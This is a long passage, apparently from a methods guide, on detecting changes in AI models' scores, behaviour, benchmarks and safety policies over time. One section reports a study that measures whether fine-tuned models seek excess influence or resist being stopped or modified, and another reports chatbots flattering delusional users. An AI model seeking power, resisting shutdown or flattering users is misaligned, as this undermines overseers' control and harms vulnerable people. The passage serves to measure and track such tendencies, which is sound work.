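Kübler and colleagues first checked that the test did not give false alarms. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, on about 25,000 questions, then repeated the run. Even with the same hardware and settings, 1.3% of the results flipped, and up to 2.8% flipped with different hardware or serving software. The cause is rounding, as with log probabilities. None of these reruns showed a significant decline.

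A count of flips alone can therefore mislead a buyer who cares about accuracy. Two compressed versions of the same model flipped 8.7% and 9.0% of the results, but the first scored slightly higher than the original and the second scored 0.79 points lower (p = 0.00002).

The smallest decline that the team reported as significant was about 0.3 points, for Llama 3.3 70B on about 20,000 questions when its server kept part of the model's working memory in an 8-bit format. The evidence for this decline is weaker than it sounds, because the team ran three tests and reported a decline if any of them gave a p-value below 0.05. That rule could in principle raise the false-alarm rate to 15%. The smallest of the three p-values was 0.025, and multiplying it by three, the standard correction, gives 0.075, which is above the threshold. This correction is probably too strict, because the actual false-alarm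 rate in the team's simulations was below 15%. The loss of 0.79 points remains clearly significant after the same correction.

Most trackers can't afford to run 20,000 questions, but they can choose questions that are more likely to reveal a change. Kübler and colleagues ran one model ten times, with some randomness, on a test of 12,032 questions. On 5,604 of them, the result was the same every time. Removing those questions nearly halved the cost of later comparisons. In one comparison, the shortened test still included 1,662 of the 1,864 questions whose result flipped. The shortened test is good for detecting change, but its scores can't be compared with published scores on the full test.

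### Why "not significant" does not mean "unchanged"

Suppose the tester had asked Heron only 100 questions and the same shares of answers had changed, with six newly wrong and four newly right. The score would again fall by two points, but the p-value would be 0.38. The 90% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, would run from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. It would be a mistake to log this result as "no change", because the test was too small to rule out a serious decline.

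An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no meaningful difference. The tester first sets a bound, the smallest difference that would matter, then tries to show that the true difference is smaller. This takes two one-sided tests, one to rule out a fall as large as the bound and one to rule out a rise as large. Both succeed at the 5% level when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the bound in both directions.

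With 1,000 questions, the interval for Heron runs from a fall of 3.6 points to a fall of 0.4. If the tester had set the bound at 5 points, the two versions would count as equivalent, even though Heron probably got slightly worse. With a bound of 3 points they would not, so a tester who picks the bound after seeing the interval can get either answer.

Significance and equivalence are separate findings, which gives four possible entries for a log.

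| | Interval inside the bound | Interval extends beyond the bound |
|---|---|---|
| **Significant difference** | Changed, but too little to matter | Changed, perhaps enough to matter |
| **No significant difference** | No change that matters | Undecided |

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) applied this method to techniques that make models cheaper to run. A second AI model rated each answer from 1 to 7, and Kaplan set the bound at 0.3 points before the main run. On 220 prompts, a version of Qwen2.5-7B with 4-bit weights counted as equivalent to the original, but a 3-bit version did not.

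One of Kaplan's null tests falls in the top-left cell. It used a technique that, apart from rounding, provably leaves the distribution of a model's answers unchanged. On a Llama model the measured difference was −0.14 points, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to −0.01. The interval excludes zero, so it would count as a decline under an ordinary test, but it lies inside the bound of 0.3. Any large study will produce a few such results by chance, and using a bound keeps a tracker from logging them as events.

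Greater precision costs more because it takes more prompts. Kaplan estimates that shrinking the margin of error from 0.11 points to 0.05 would take about 1,100 prompts instead of 220. Results on hard tasks also vary when the model hasn't changed. One unmodified model, given the same 40 difficult mathematics and programming problems twice, got the same result on only 31.

### Calibrating a test of behaviour

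A laboratory checks a scale by weighing the same object twice and by weighing objects of known mass. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) checked tests of how models tend to behave in much the same way. One set of questions tested whether a model would turn down chances to gain more resources or influence than its task required. Another tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each set had 30 questions, each in six wordings, for a total of 180 prompts per set. An AI classifier labelled the replies.

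Kaplan ran a null test by sampling every model twice and comparing the two samples. In 40 comparisons on the self-interest questions, the 95% interval excluded zero twice, which is the 5% expected by chance. The classifier caused only 2% to 16% of the noise, and most of the rest came from the models' randomness. More questions would therefore improve the measurement more than a better classifier would.

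To make reference models with known differences, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Earlier research had found that such training can make a model behave worse in unrelated areas. Each result is the difference from a copy trained only on correct answers, because even harmless training can change a model. For example, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on correct answers alone.

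The six wordings of a question aren't six independent pieces of evidence, since a model that answers one badly will probably answer the others badly too. Kaplan therefore calculated the intervals by resampling whole questions. The computer draws 30 questions at random, allowing repeats, takes all six wordings of each, recalculates the difference, and does this 10,000 times. The spread of the results gives the interval. In some comparisons the overlap between wordings tripled the variance, so 180 replies gave about as much information as 60 independent ones.

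Kaplan also reports the smallest change that each comparison would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. On the self-interest questions, this was about 3 points for Qwen with step-by-step reasoning, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without it and for Llama. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many questions.

The most important result came from running the same fine-tuned copies of Qwen with reasoning on and off. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable answers to the self-interest questions.

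| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning on** | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| **Reasoning off** | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

After training on data in which three-quarters of the answers were harmful, the model looked unchanged as long as it reasoned before answering. The 90% interval for the difference was within 3 points of zero, but it didn't account for variation between servers, which was also up to 3 points. With reasoning off, the same weights gave acceptable answers 30 points less often. On medical questions that weren't in the training data, 2% of answers were harmful with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

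A limit on how much a model could have changed applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan found that about 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before it finished, removed most of the difference at the 75% level. This may be because the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers directly, or because reasoning lets the model's original safety training take effect. With reasoning on, the model gave acceptable answers about 95% of the time. That left little room to see differences and may also explain part of the effect, but it can't account for a gap of 30 points.

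This can lead someone tracking a commercial model to misdate a change. Suppose Larkfield retrains Heron in March and shortens its default reasoning in August. Someone who tests only with the default settings might find nothing in March and a sharp decline in August, then attribute the decline to the August change even though the weights had shifted five months earlier. Testing with reasoning both on and off would catch the shift in March. Kaplan tested only two small models and changed them deliberately, so nobody yet knows how often a provider's ordinary update has this effect.

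### Telling a step from day-to-day variation

A monitor needs repeated measurements, preferably more than one a day, to tell whether a change was sudden or gradual, which a before-and-after comparison can't show. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) put the same questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, through their ordinary user interfaces. Each scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents, from −5 to +5, and the benefits of 15 imagined reforms, from 1 to 5.

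The difference between two runs on the same day measures the noise. The two scores for a presidential action differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points for the Claude and Gemini chatbots and 0.55 for Mistral's. Runs one day apart differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev shuffled the list of items each day but used the same order for both of that day's runs, so the comparison between days also included the effect of the new order. The chatbots themselves were probably not changing overnight. For every chatbot except Mistral's, the difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points as the time between runs increased from one day to 25.

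Mistral's chatbot changed abruptly on 27 September, the fifteenth day.

| Mistral's judgments of presidential actions | Days 1–14 | Days 15–30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Average size of score, ignoring the sign** | 3.20 | 2.50 |
| **Average confidence, from 1 to 5** | 4.05 | 2.92 |
| **Average length of comment, in characters** | 30.8 | 89.5 |
| **Difference between two runs on the same day** | 0.66 | 0.46 |

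On every day after the change, Mistral's average confidence was lower and its comments were longer than on any day before it. A permutation test, which shuffled the days between the two periods a million times, gave p-values below 0.0001 for the first three rows. Changes to the interface independently support the timing. Mistral renamed an option on the day of the change, and the separate "Think" mode disappeared the next day. Mistral's release notes described a gradual move of accounts to a new system from 14 September, but didn't name the model behind it. Dating the change from the notes alone would have put it 13 days too early for this account.

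Mistral's scores changed in a single step, but averaging the differences by the gap between runs makes the change look like slow drift. The average difference rose steadily from 0.67 points to about 1.0 as the gap grew, because more pairs of days fell on opposite sides of the step. Only 1 of the 29 pairs one day apart spans the step, compared with 7 of the 23 pairs a week apart and 14 of the 16 pairs two weeks apart. Plotting the daily scores in order shows the sudden change.

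Vasilyev also found two temporary changes. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, wrote comments about 16% longer, and rated the reforms lower. Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral scores on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, then returned to normal on the release date. Both suggest that the service changed, but because Vasilyev used the chat interface, they don't show that Anthropic altered the weights behind an API identifier.

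The evidence for the Opus change needs more care than the evidence for Mistral's. Vasilyev picked out the five days because their scores looked odd, so testing only those days would exaggerate the result. The formal test therefore compared all nine days before the release with all the days from it onward. 11 of 12 measures differed significantly, even though the first group included four ordinary days. Permutation tests like these also assume that the days are interchangeable. If neighbouring days tend to be similar, runs of unusual days will occur by chance more often than the p-values indicate.

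### ChatGPT-5 under one name, two months apart

A large difference can be convincing even with two dates, if a control shows that the test stayed the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how chatbots respond to users who seem to be slipping into delusions or conspiracy theories. An AI model played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. Graders marked harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. They also rated the strength of each instance.

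In early October 2025 the team tested `gpt-5-chat-latest`, an alias for whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using. They compared the results with a mid-August test of the same alias, which used the same 14 opening messages. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one in August, but the balance had reversed by a similar margin in October. ChatGPT-4o's results stayed about the same over those two months, so a change in the simulated user or the grading is unlikely to explain the reversal.

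The direction of the reversal is more certain than its size. GPT-5 graded the conversations in that comparison, but when human assistants graded the October conversations, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by 5.05 to 1.95, or about 2.6 to 1. Fourteen conversations are also a small sample, although they are enough to detect a swing this large.

Kirgis and colleagues cite the reversal as a reason for companies to be more open about updates. OpenAI did disclose one update that fits the reversal. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to respond better to people in distress. The addendum labels the two versions "gpt-5-aug-15" and "gpt-5-oct-3", though API customers saw one name throughout. On a test of conversations involving delusions, psychosis or mania, the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policy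 rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. OpenAI built the test from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the gain in ordinary conversations was probably smaller.

This update is the most likely cause of the reversal, but we can't be sure. Kirgis and colleagues don't give the exact day of their October test, and OpenAI may have re-pointed the alias on a different date from the ChatGPT update. OpenAI published the addendum on 27 October, so a tracker who waited for it would have logged the change more than three weeks late.

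The same study shows why a tracker shouldn't switch between the API and the chat app partway through a series. Human graders gave ChatGPT-4o an average of 12.7 for harmful behaviour per turn through the API, but 7.4 in the app.

### Opposite shifts behind one score

OpenAI's October update more than tripled the mental-health score but made factual answers slightly less accurate. On SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of false answers rose from 49% to 52%. An average of all the scores would show a clear improvement and hide the decline in factual accuracy.

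Shifts can also cancel out completely. Suppose Heron answers 500 medical questions and 500 programming questions before and after an update.

| | Newly wrong | Newly right | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Medicine** | 50 | 20 | −6 points |
| **Programming** | 10 | 40 | +6 points |
| **All questions** | 60 | 60 | 0 |

McNemar's test on all 1,000 questions shows no significant change in the overall score (p = 0.54), but on the medical questions alone it gives a p-value of about 0.0002. However, checking many subjects separately also produces more false alarms.

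Kübler and colleagues offer two ways to allow for this. The first takes the subject with the most significant decline and uses simulation to find how often an unchanged model would have a worst subject that bad. The second, Fisher's method, combines the p-values from all the subjects:

X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

A single very small p-value makes X large. For Heron, the test for a decline gives a p-value of about 0.0002 in medicine and almost 1 in programming, so X is about 17 and the combined p-value is about 0.002. A single pooled test works best when an update affects every subject in the same way. All three methods detect only declines, so the tester would have to test for increases instead to detect the gain in programming.

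Kaplan came across the problem while designing the questions about self-interest and oversight. In a preliminary test of seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score fell by 2.6 points after harmful training, well within the noise, but the self-interest part of it fell by about 18 points. When Kaplan wrote new questions on self-interest and tested again, the fall was 12 points. A somewhat smaller fall was to be expected, because a result picked out for being large probably owes part of its size to luck.

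The mix of questions also affects which changes a monitor detects. In Kaplan's study of cheaper ways to run models, storing the weights in 3 bits lowered ratings by 0.1 points on simple arithmetic problems but by 1.1 on mathematics problems with several steps. Skipping some of the model's layers lowered ratings by 0.7 points on English prose, but cut correct answers on the harder mathematics problems from 19 to 6 out of 27. A monitor made up mostly of easy questions would have passed changes that badly affected people doing harder work.

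Even within one subject, a small change in the total can hide larger ones. GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4% between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Up to 8% of the answers could have gone from right to wrong, and up to 4% from wrong to right. Averages over a conversation lose information in the same way. In the chat app, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often. ChatGPT-4o's suggestions peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's became more frequent and peaked near the end, when a user drawn further into a delusion would need them more.

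## Keeping a series comparable when a model, test or grader is replaced

A before-and-after comparison works only if the questions and the grading stay the same, and over several years they rarely do. Questions become too easy for newer models, and providers retire both the models under test and the models that grade them. Replacing the questions, the tested model or the grader can cause a series break, a point in the record where earlier values are not comparable with later ones.

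### How a score can move while the model stays the same

METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In January 2026, METR replaced version 1.0 of this measure with version 1.1 (METR, 2026). The update added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or were easy to cheat on. METR published time horizons under both versions for seven models.

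| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

METR attributes the differences mainly to the new tasks and to chance. All but one of the new values lie within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals were wide. GPT-5's, for example, ran from 68 to 281 minutes.

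Time horizon estimates fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, so progress now looks faster. From GPT-4 (1106) to GPT-5, the time horizon grew 16-fold in version 1.0 and 59-fold in version 1.1. Combining the GPT-4 figure from the old version with the GPT-5 figure from the new one would give 25-fold, which is wrong under either version. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR calls this 20% faster progress, but a 21% shorter doubling time means growth is about 26% faster. The two trends also use slightly different sets of models, which may explain part of the difference in doubling time.

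METR changed its test software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran a few models on both sets of tasks with both programs. These are o3's time horizons in minutes.

| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Old tasks** | 94 | 78 |
| **New tasks** | 116 | 119 |

Changing the software lowered o3's estimated time horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks and made almost no difference on the new ones. The confidence intervals are wide enough for chance to explain much of this. But if METR had run only the old tasks on the old software and the new tasks on the new software, it would have seen a rise from 94 to 119 minutes and couldn't have told how much came from the software.

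A score can also change without anyone running the model again. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, a mistake in METR's code made the curves too shallow. Correcting it lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models (METR, March 2026).

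The curve can even lower a model's score when its results improve. When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the fitted curve became steeper and the time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

METR kept the name "Time Horizon 1.1" after the March correction, so the version number alone doesn't identify the method. METR's live page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists the correction and its date. But in an August 2026 copy of the page, the FAQ still gives GPT-5's time horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, which is close to the version 1.0 value.

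Replacing the grader has a similar effect, as the gap between GPT-5's grades and people's grades in the study by Kirgis and colleagues suggests. Suppose a grading model accepts 70% of Heron's replies in January, and its successor accepts 66% in June. Heron seems to have got 4 points worse. If the tester kept the January replies, the new grader can mark those too. If it accepts 64% of them, Heron has improved by 2 points, and the stricter grading lowered its score by 6.

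### When the old model can no longer run

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had a version 1.0 value. Some of the rest were no longer available. Others, such as GPT-2, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, or were too far behind the best models to affect the trend.

Once a provider shuts down a closed model, nobody can run it on a new test, and its series ends. To link that series to the next model's, a tester has to run both models before the shutdown. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) suggests that few developers would do this in time. Kim searched GitHub for commits that replaced retired models and services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found 22,555 candidates, of which 5,139 matched an official retirement. Of these, 3,933 came after the shutdown. Two people checked a sample of 300 matches and judged 62% to be genuine migrations.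 After correcting for this, Kim estimates that 82% of migrations came after the shutdown.

Kim's abstract also says that these applications had already started failing, but that goes further than the evidence. The two checkers classified only 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to working products. Another 45% looked like planned changes with no mention of a fault, and some developers had probably stopped using the model earlier and tidied the code later. Late commits still leave little chance of an overlap between the old and new models. Only 4.5% of the matched commit messages mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite.

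Longer notice seems to help developers migrate before shutdown. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, and 89% of migrations from its models came after shutdown, compared with 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. However, the Assistants API is an interface, not a model, so leaving it meant rewriting code, which may have made developers plan ahead. OpenAI gave 183 days' notice for `gpt-4-vision-preview`, and 97% of migrations still came after shutdown.

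A series can also appear to continue after its model is gone. In about 8% of the genuine migrations, the application had hidden the resulting error from its users. One program for identifying dog breeds, for example, answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A monitor that recorded only the final answers would have shown this as a change in the model's behaviour, even though the model no longer existed.

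Research papers face the same problem on a larger scale. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the models named in 74,029 papers on language processing. Of these papers, 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of those 20,575 papers relied on at least one version whose retirement had been announced by its provider, and 34.3% relied on at least one that had shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used had shut down, so nobody can repeat those experiments through an official service.

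Only 14.0% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot. Dong and colleagues matched many of the others by family name, so they gave a paper that names only "GPT-4" the retirement date of the whole family. This makes the dates for individual papers uncertain. Without an exact snapshot, a reader who wanted to rerun the experiment on a surviving model also often couldn't tell which one to choose.

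### Running the old and new methods side by side

Statistics offices have long faced this problem. The Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 US households, is the source of the country's unemployment rate. In January 1994 it switched to a new questionnaire and new ways of collecting answers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had tested the new version from July 1992 to December 1993 on a separate sample about one-fifth the size of the main one. The 1993 comparison suggested that the new methods would raise the measured unemployment rate by 0.45 percentage points, a rise that economists could have mistaken for lost jobs if the two versions had not overlapped.

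The redesign affected many of the survey's estimates, so one adjustment for the headline rate wasn't enough, as *The CPS After the Redesign* (Polivka and Miller, 1995) explains. By the same reasoning, an AI test with separate scores for medicine and programming needs a link for each score. The survey also began using population figures based on the 1990 census in the same month as the redesign. *Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994* (Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb) describes that change separately, much as METR separated its new tasks from its new software.

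BLS had to compare different households, so chance differences between the samples added to the error. AI testers can avoid this by giving the same model snapshot both versions of a test.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Methods changes and official statistics* also recommends parallel running to British statisticians. New Zealand guidance, *Managing data changes for comparison over time*, tells agencies to identify and explain every break. Where possible, they should also publish a consistent series for earlier years, analyse how the old and new figures differ, and explain whether the revision affects their earlier conclusions. Backcasting means estimating what the new method would have shown in the past.

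METR follows much of this advice. It publishes both versions of its series, along with the raw data and analysis code. For the long trend from 2019, it joined the version 1.0 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the version 1.1 values for later models, without converting them, and labelled the result "stitched". The doubling time was about 196 days, the same as in version 1.0. We would expect some agreement because the two trends share their first three points.

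### Calculating the link

Suppose Larkfield's retired models took an old test, Heron 3 took only its replacement, and Heron 2 took both, scoring 60 on the old test and 48 on the new one. A tester can link the series by subtracting 12 points from every old score (an additive link) or by multiplying every old score by 48 / 60 = 0.8 (a ratio link).

| Model | Old test | New test, additive link | New test, ratio link |
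|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 1 | 30 | 18 | 24 |
| Heron 2 | 60 | 48 (measured) | 48 (measured) |
| Heron Max | 90 | 78 | 72 |
| Heron 3 | Not run | 75 (measured) | 75 (measured) |

Heron 3 is worse than the retired Heron Max with the additive link but better with the ratio link. The gain from Heron 1 to Heron 3 is 57 points with one link and 51 with the other.

The right link depends on what changed in the test. If the new version replaces 12 points' worth of questions that every model got right with questions that every model gets wrong, each model loses 12 points and the additive link is correct. If a stricter grader rejects one in five of each model's previously accepted answers, the ratio link is correct. An additive link can give impossible scores, since subtracting 12 from a model's old score of 5 gives −7.

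Heron 2 can't settle the matter, because both links fit its scores perfectly. Suppose the tester also runs Heron Mini, which scores 20 on the old test and 14 on the new one. The additive link predicted 8 and the ratio link predicted 16, so both are wrong. A straight line does fit the two models:

new score = 0.85 × old score − 3

But a line can be drawn through any two points, so the tester needs a third model to check it. If a model that scores 80 on the old test scores close to 65 on the new one, the line holds up, at least between 20 and 80. Heron Max, at 90, would still be outside the range the tester has checked.

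In METR's data, a converted value can depend heavily on the model used to link the two versions. Claude Opus 4.1 has a version 1.0 time horizon of 114 minutes and no version 1.1 value. A ratio link based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet would convert it to 122 minutes, one based on GPT-5 to 177, and one based on GPT-4 (1106) to 48. The geometric mean of the ratios for the five models from 2025 gives 140 minutes, a more sensible estimate because those models are closer to Opus 4.1 in ability. An additive link would be worse here. GPT-5 gained 76 minutes between versions, and adding that to GPT-4 (1106)'s version 1.0 value would give 84.5 minutes, when METR measured 3.6 in version 1.1.

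Even a ratio link may not hold across the whole range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that, among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. In that range, a small change in a model's success rate can change its time horizon a lot, which may be why the two GPT-4 values fell so sharply.

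A change of tasks can also affect one model's result much more than others'. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, most models' 50% time horizons moved by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop reflects how much a few tasks can matter. A tester who had used only Opus 4.6 to link the two sets would have cut every other model's time horizon by 40% as well.

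Growth rates are often safer to compare than levels, because multiplying every value by the same number leaves the doubling time unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. Counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. METR's January revision changed the doubling time since 2023 more, because it moved the time horizons of old and new models in opposite directions.

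### What to keep for a later link

Tests of the strongest models quickly stop being useful. Since May 2026, METR has warned that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. A tester should therefore prepare for the next break in the series while the old model and test still work.

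The most useful record to keep is every full reply, not just its mark, so that a new grader can mark the replies of a retired model. Stored replies don't show how that model would have answered new questions, but results for each question allow a comparison on the questions that both versions of a test share. METR left 102 of its 170 original tasks unchanged, so a tester with the old results could compare a retired model with a new one on those tasks. The comparison would be less informative about long tasks, since many of those are new, and it would still include any effect of the new software.

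The tester also needs the exact prompts (including the system prompt), sampling settings, tools and version of the test software. Dong and colleagues propose a checklist for papers. It covers each model's exact version, the platform used to access it, whether the provider has announced the model's retirement, the cost, and a plan for repeating the work after the model has gone.

The grader needs the same treatment as the model under test. Its name isn't enough to identify it if the provider can point that name at a different model, and the provider will eventually retire a closed grader. Storing an open-weight grader with its hash avoids both problems. With a closed grader, the tester can keep a few hundred replies that people have marked and check each new grader's marks against theirs.

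A frozen open-weight model can act as a reference. The tester stores its weights and serving software and runs the model whenever the test is run. If its score falls together with Heron's, the test or the grader has probably changed.

One reference model may not be enough, because a change in the test can affect some models and not others. On METR's old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria than with Inspect, while the other three models compared showed no significant difference. Using several reference models of different ability reduces this risk and provides the extra points needed to check a link. But open models are usually weaker than the best closed ones, so they can't show how a revised test affects scores at the top of the range. For that, the tester has to run the closed models on the new test before they become unavailable. METR ran GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview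 on the new tasks, using the old software, while it still had access to them.

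## Comparing successive versions of company policies

A saved copy of an old policy stays readable after a company has retired every model it covered. Companies revise policies on a separate schedule from their models, and a policy's text doesn't vary by chance as a model's replies do. Deciding which edits matter is hard because many leave the rules unchanged, but changing one word can halve an obligation.

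### Saving and cleaning each version

The first step is to save each version as published and hash the file. The company's explanation of each revision should be saved too, because companies overwrite these explanations. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy linked to a help article about what had changed. A year later, the same address held OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), which covers only the next revision. Before that revision took effect, the article was titled *We're updating our Usage Policies*.

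The next step is to remove everything that isn't policy text, such as menus, footers, buttons and print times. One copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) is a six-page printout from 3 October 2025, and another is a four-page printout from 7 November. Both include the time of printing, so the two files would have different hashes even if every rule matched. A tracker can store one hash for the original file and another for the cleaned text. If only the first hash changes, the policy text is the same.

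Automated monitors often log changes to a page's presentation that leave the policy itself unchanged. On 5 September 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a change to OpenAI's Safety Standards page, with different hashes before and after. Its summary reported that OpenAI had removed several links to system cards and added a "Load more" button. The cards were still available through that button. ConductAtlas explained this further down and rated the change low in severity and neutral in direction, so a careful reader would not be misled, but a count of policy changes would include it. ConductAtlas had also logged altered spacing around three links in OpenAI's API data policy in May, and a translation and interface update to the usage policies in June that left the policy language unchanged.

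Cleaning captured pages before comparing them can also remove real changes. A tracker that strips out every list of links, because such lists often rotate, would miss OpenAI withdrawing a system card. It's safer for the capture software to press the button that expands the list, save the full list and compare it with the earlier version.

### Tracing each commitment

Comparison software can then align the two texts by pairing each passage with the most similar one in the new version. Like Git's similarity score, this matching doesn't account for meaning. Microsoft once promised in its safety framework to discuss possible improvements every six months, but in the February 2026 version it promises to do so at least every twelve. The later sentence keeps 17 of the earlier one's 18 words but halves how often Microsoft has to hold the discussion.

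Someone therefore has to match each commitment to its counterpart in the other version and judge what happened to it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) does this for frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies explain how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. It defines a commitment as any statement that binds the company to a practice, from "must" down to "may", and gives each commitment one of six codes.

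| Code | What happened to the commitment |
|---|---|
| **Retained** | The obligation is the same, perhaps reworded or in another section |
| **Strengthened** | It now demands more |
| **Weakened** | It now demands less |
| **Removed** | It has no counterpart |
| **Relocated** | It survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations |
| **Added** | It has no predecessor |

Zhu counts a change as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. Some of the rules, like a lawyer's, depend on exact wording. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is material, because the list helps define the scope, but dropping one from a list that begins with "for example" leaves the commitment unchanged.

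The number of changes recorded between two versions of a policy depends on what is counted. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 24 February 2026 and version 3.1 on 2 April, along with a redline, a copy marked up to show every edit. The redline contains 15 edits. Six are editorial: the version number, the date, two single-word insertions, the changelog entry and a sentence that permits something without requiring it. The other nine make five material changes, weakening four commitments and adding one, while 56 commitments stay the same. Counting version numbers would therefore give one change, counting edits would give 15, and tracing commitments would give five.

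Anthropic also summarized the revision in a version history and a changelog. Together they describe three of the five material changes. The changelog mentions a fourth, to how Anthropic uses internal feedback on its risk reports, but not whether it made the rule stricter or looser. Neither text mentions the fifth, a change in the comparison used to decide when an internal model needs a risk report. The redline marks the fourth and fifth changes, but readers have to work out whether each one makes the rule stricter or looser.

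### Commitments that move to another document

A commitment that disappears from one document may still be in force in another. When Anthropic moved from version 2.2 of its policy to 3.0, it dropped a passage on security audits. Zhu first coded the passage as removed, then found a counterpart in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and changed the code to "relocated". The new passage is much less specific. In the old one, Anthropic expected sampling-based audits and periodic tests by outside experts with a strong reputation, while the new one describes controls that Anthropic regularly tests and has independently reviewed. The code "relocated" doesn't show that the commitment got weaker, so a tracker should record location and strength separately.

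The companion document must also have existed when the new version was published. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework 13 months after version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, so Zhu did not search it for commitments that version 2 had dropped. A tracker that included it could fail to record a year in which a commitment was absent.

A rule can also move into a policy from another document. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, has a long passage against using OpenAI's models to train substitutes for them. The October 2025 version has no such passage, but OpenAI says it has clarified existing restrictions. Before coding the passage as added, a tracker would need to compare it with OpenAI's other terms from before November 2026.

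Some companies replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such re-uploads. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname in Google DeepMind's acknowledgements or repaired text in Microsoft's file. Two were material, both in the same Meta file. Meta published version 1.1 of its framework in February 2025, and by 28 March it had changed the text but kept the version number. The original covered models that would match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models, but the replacement covered only those that would exceed them. Meta also changed the trigger for withholding a model from a catastrophic outcome to a threat scenario. A citation of "version 1.1" without a hash or a date could therefore refer to either text.

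### OpenAI's rule on professional advice

In early November 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI had banned ChatGPT from giving medical and legal advice. Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Sets Policy Against Legal, Medical Advice*, wrote that individuals could no longer use OpenAI's products to provide any such advice. OpenAI had posted the policy by 3 October, a month before the reports, and it took effect on 29 October. A log of this event should record when the policy was posted, when it took effect and when it was reported.

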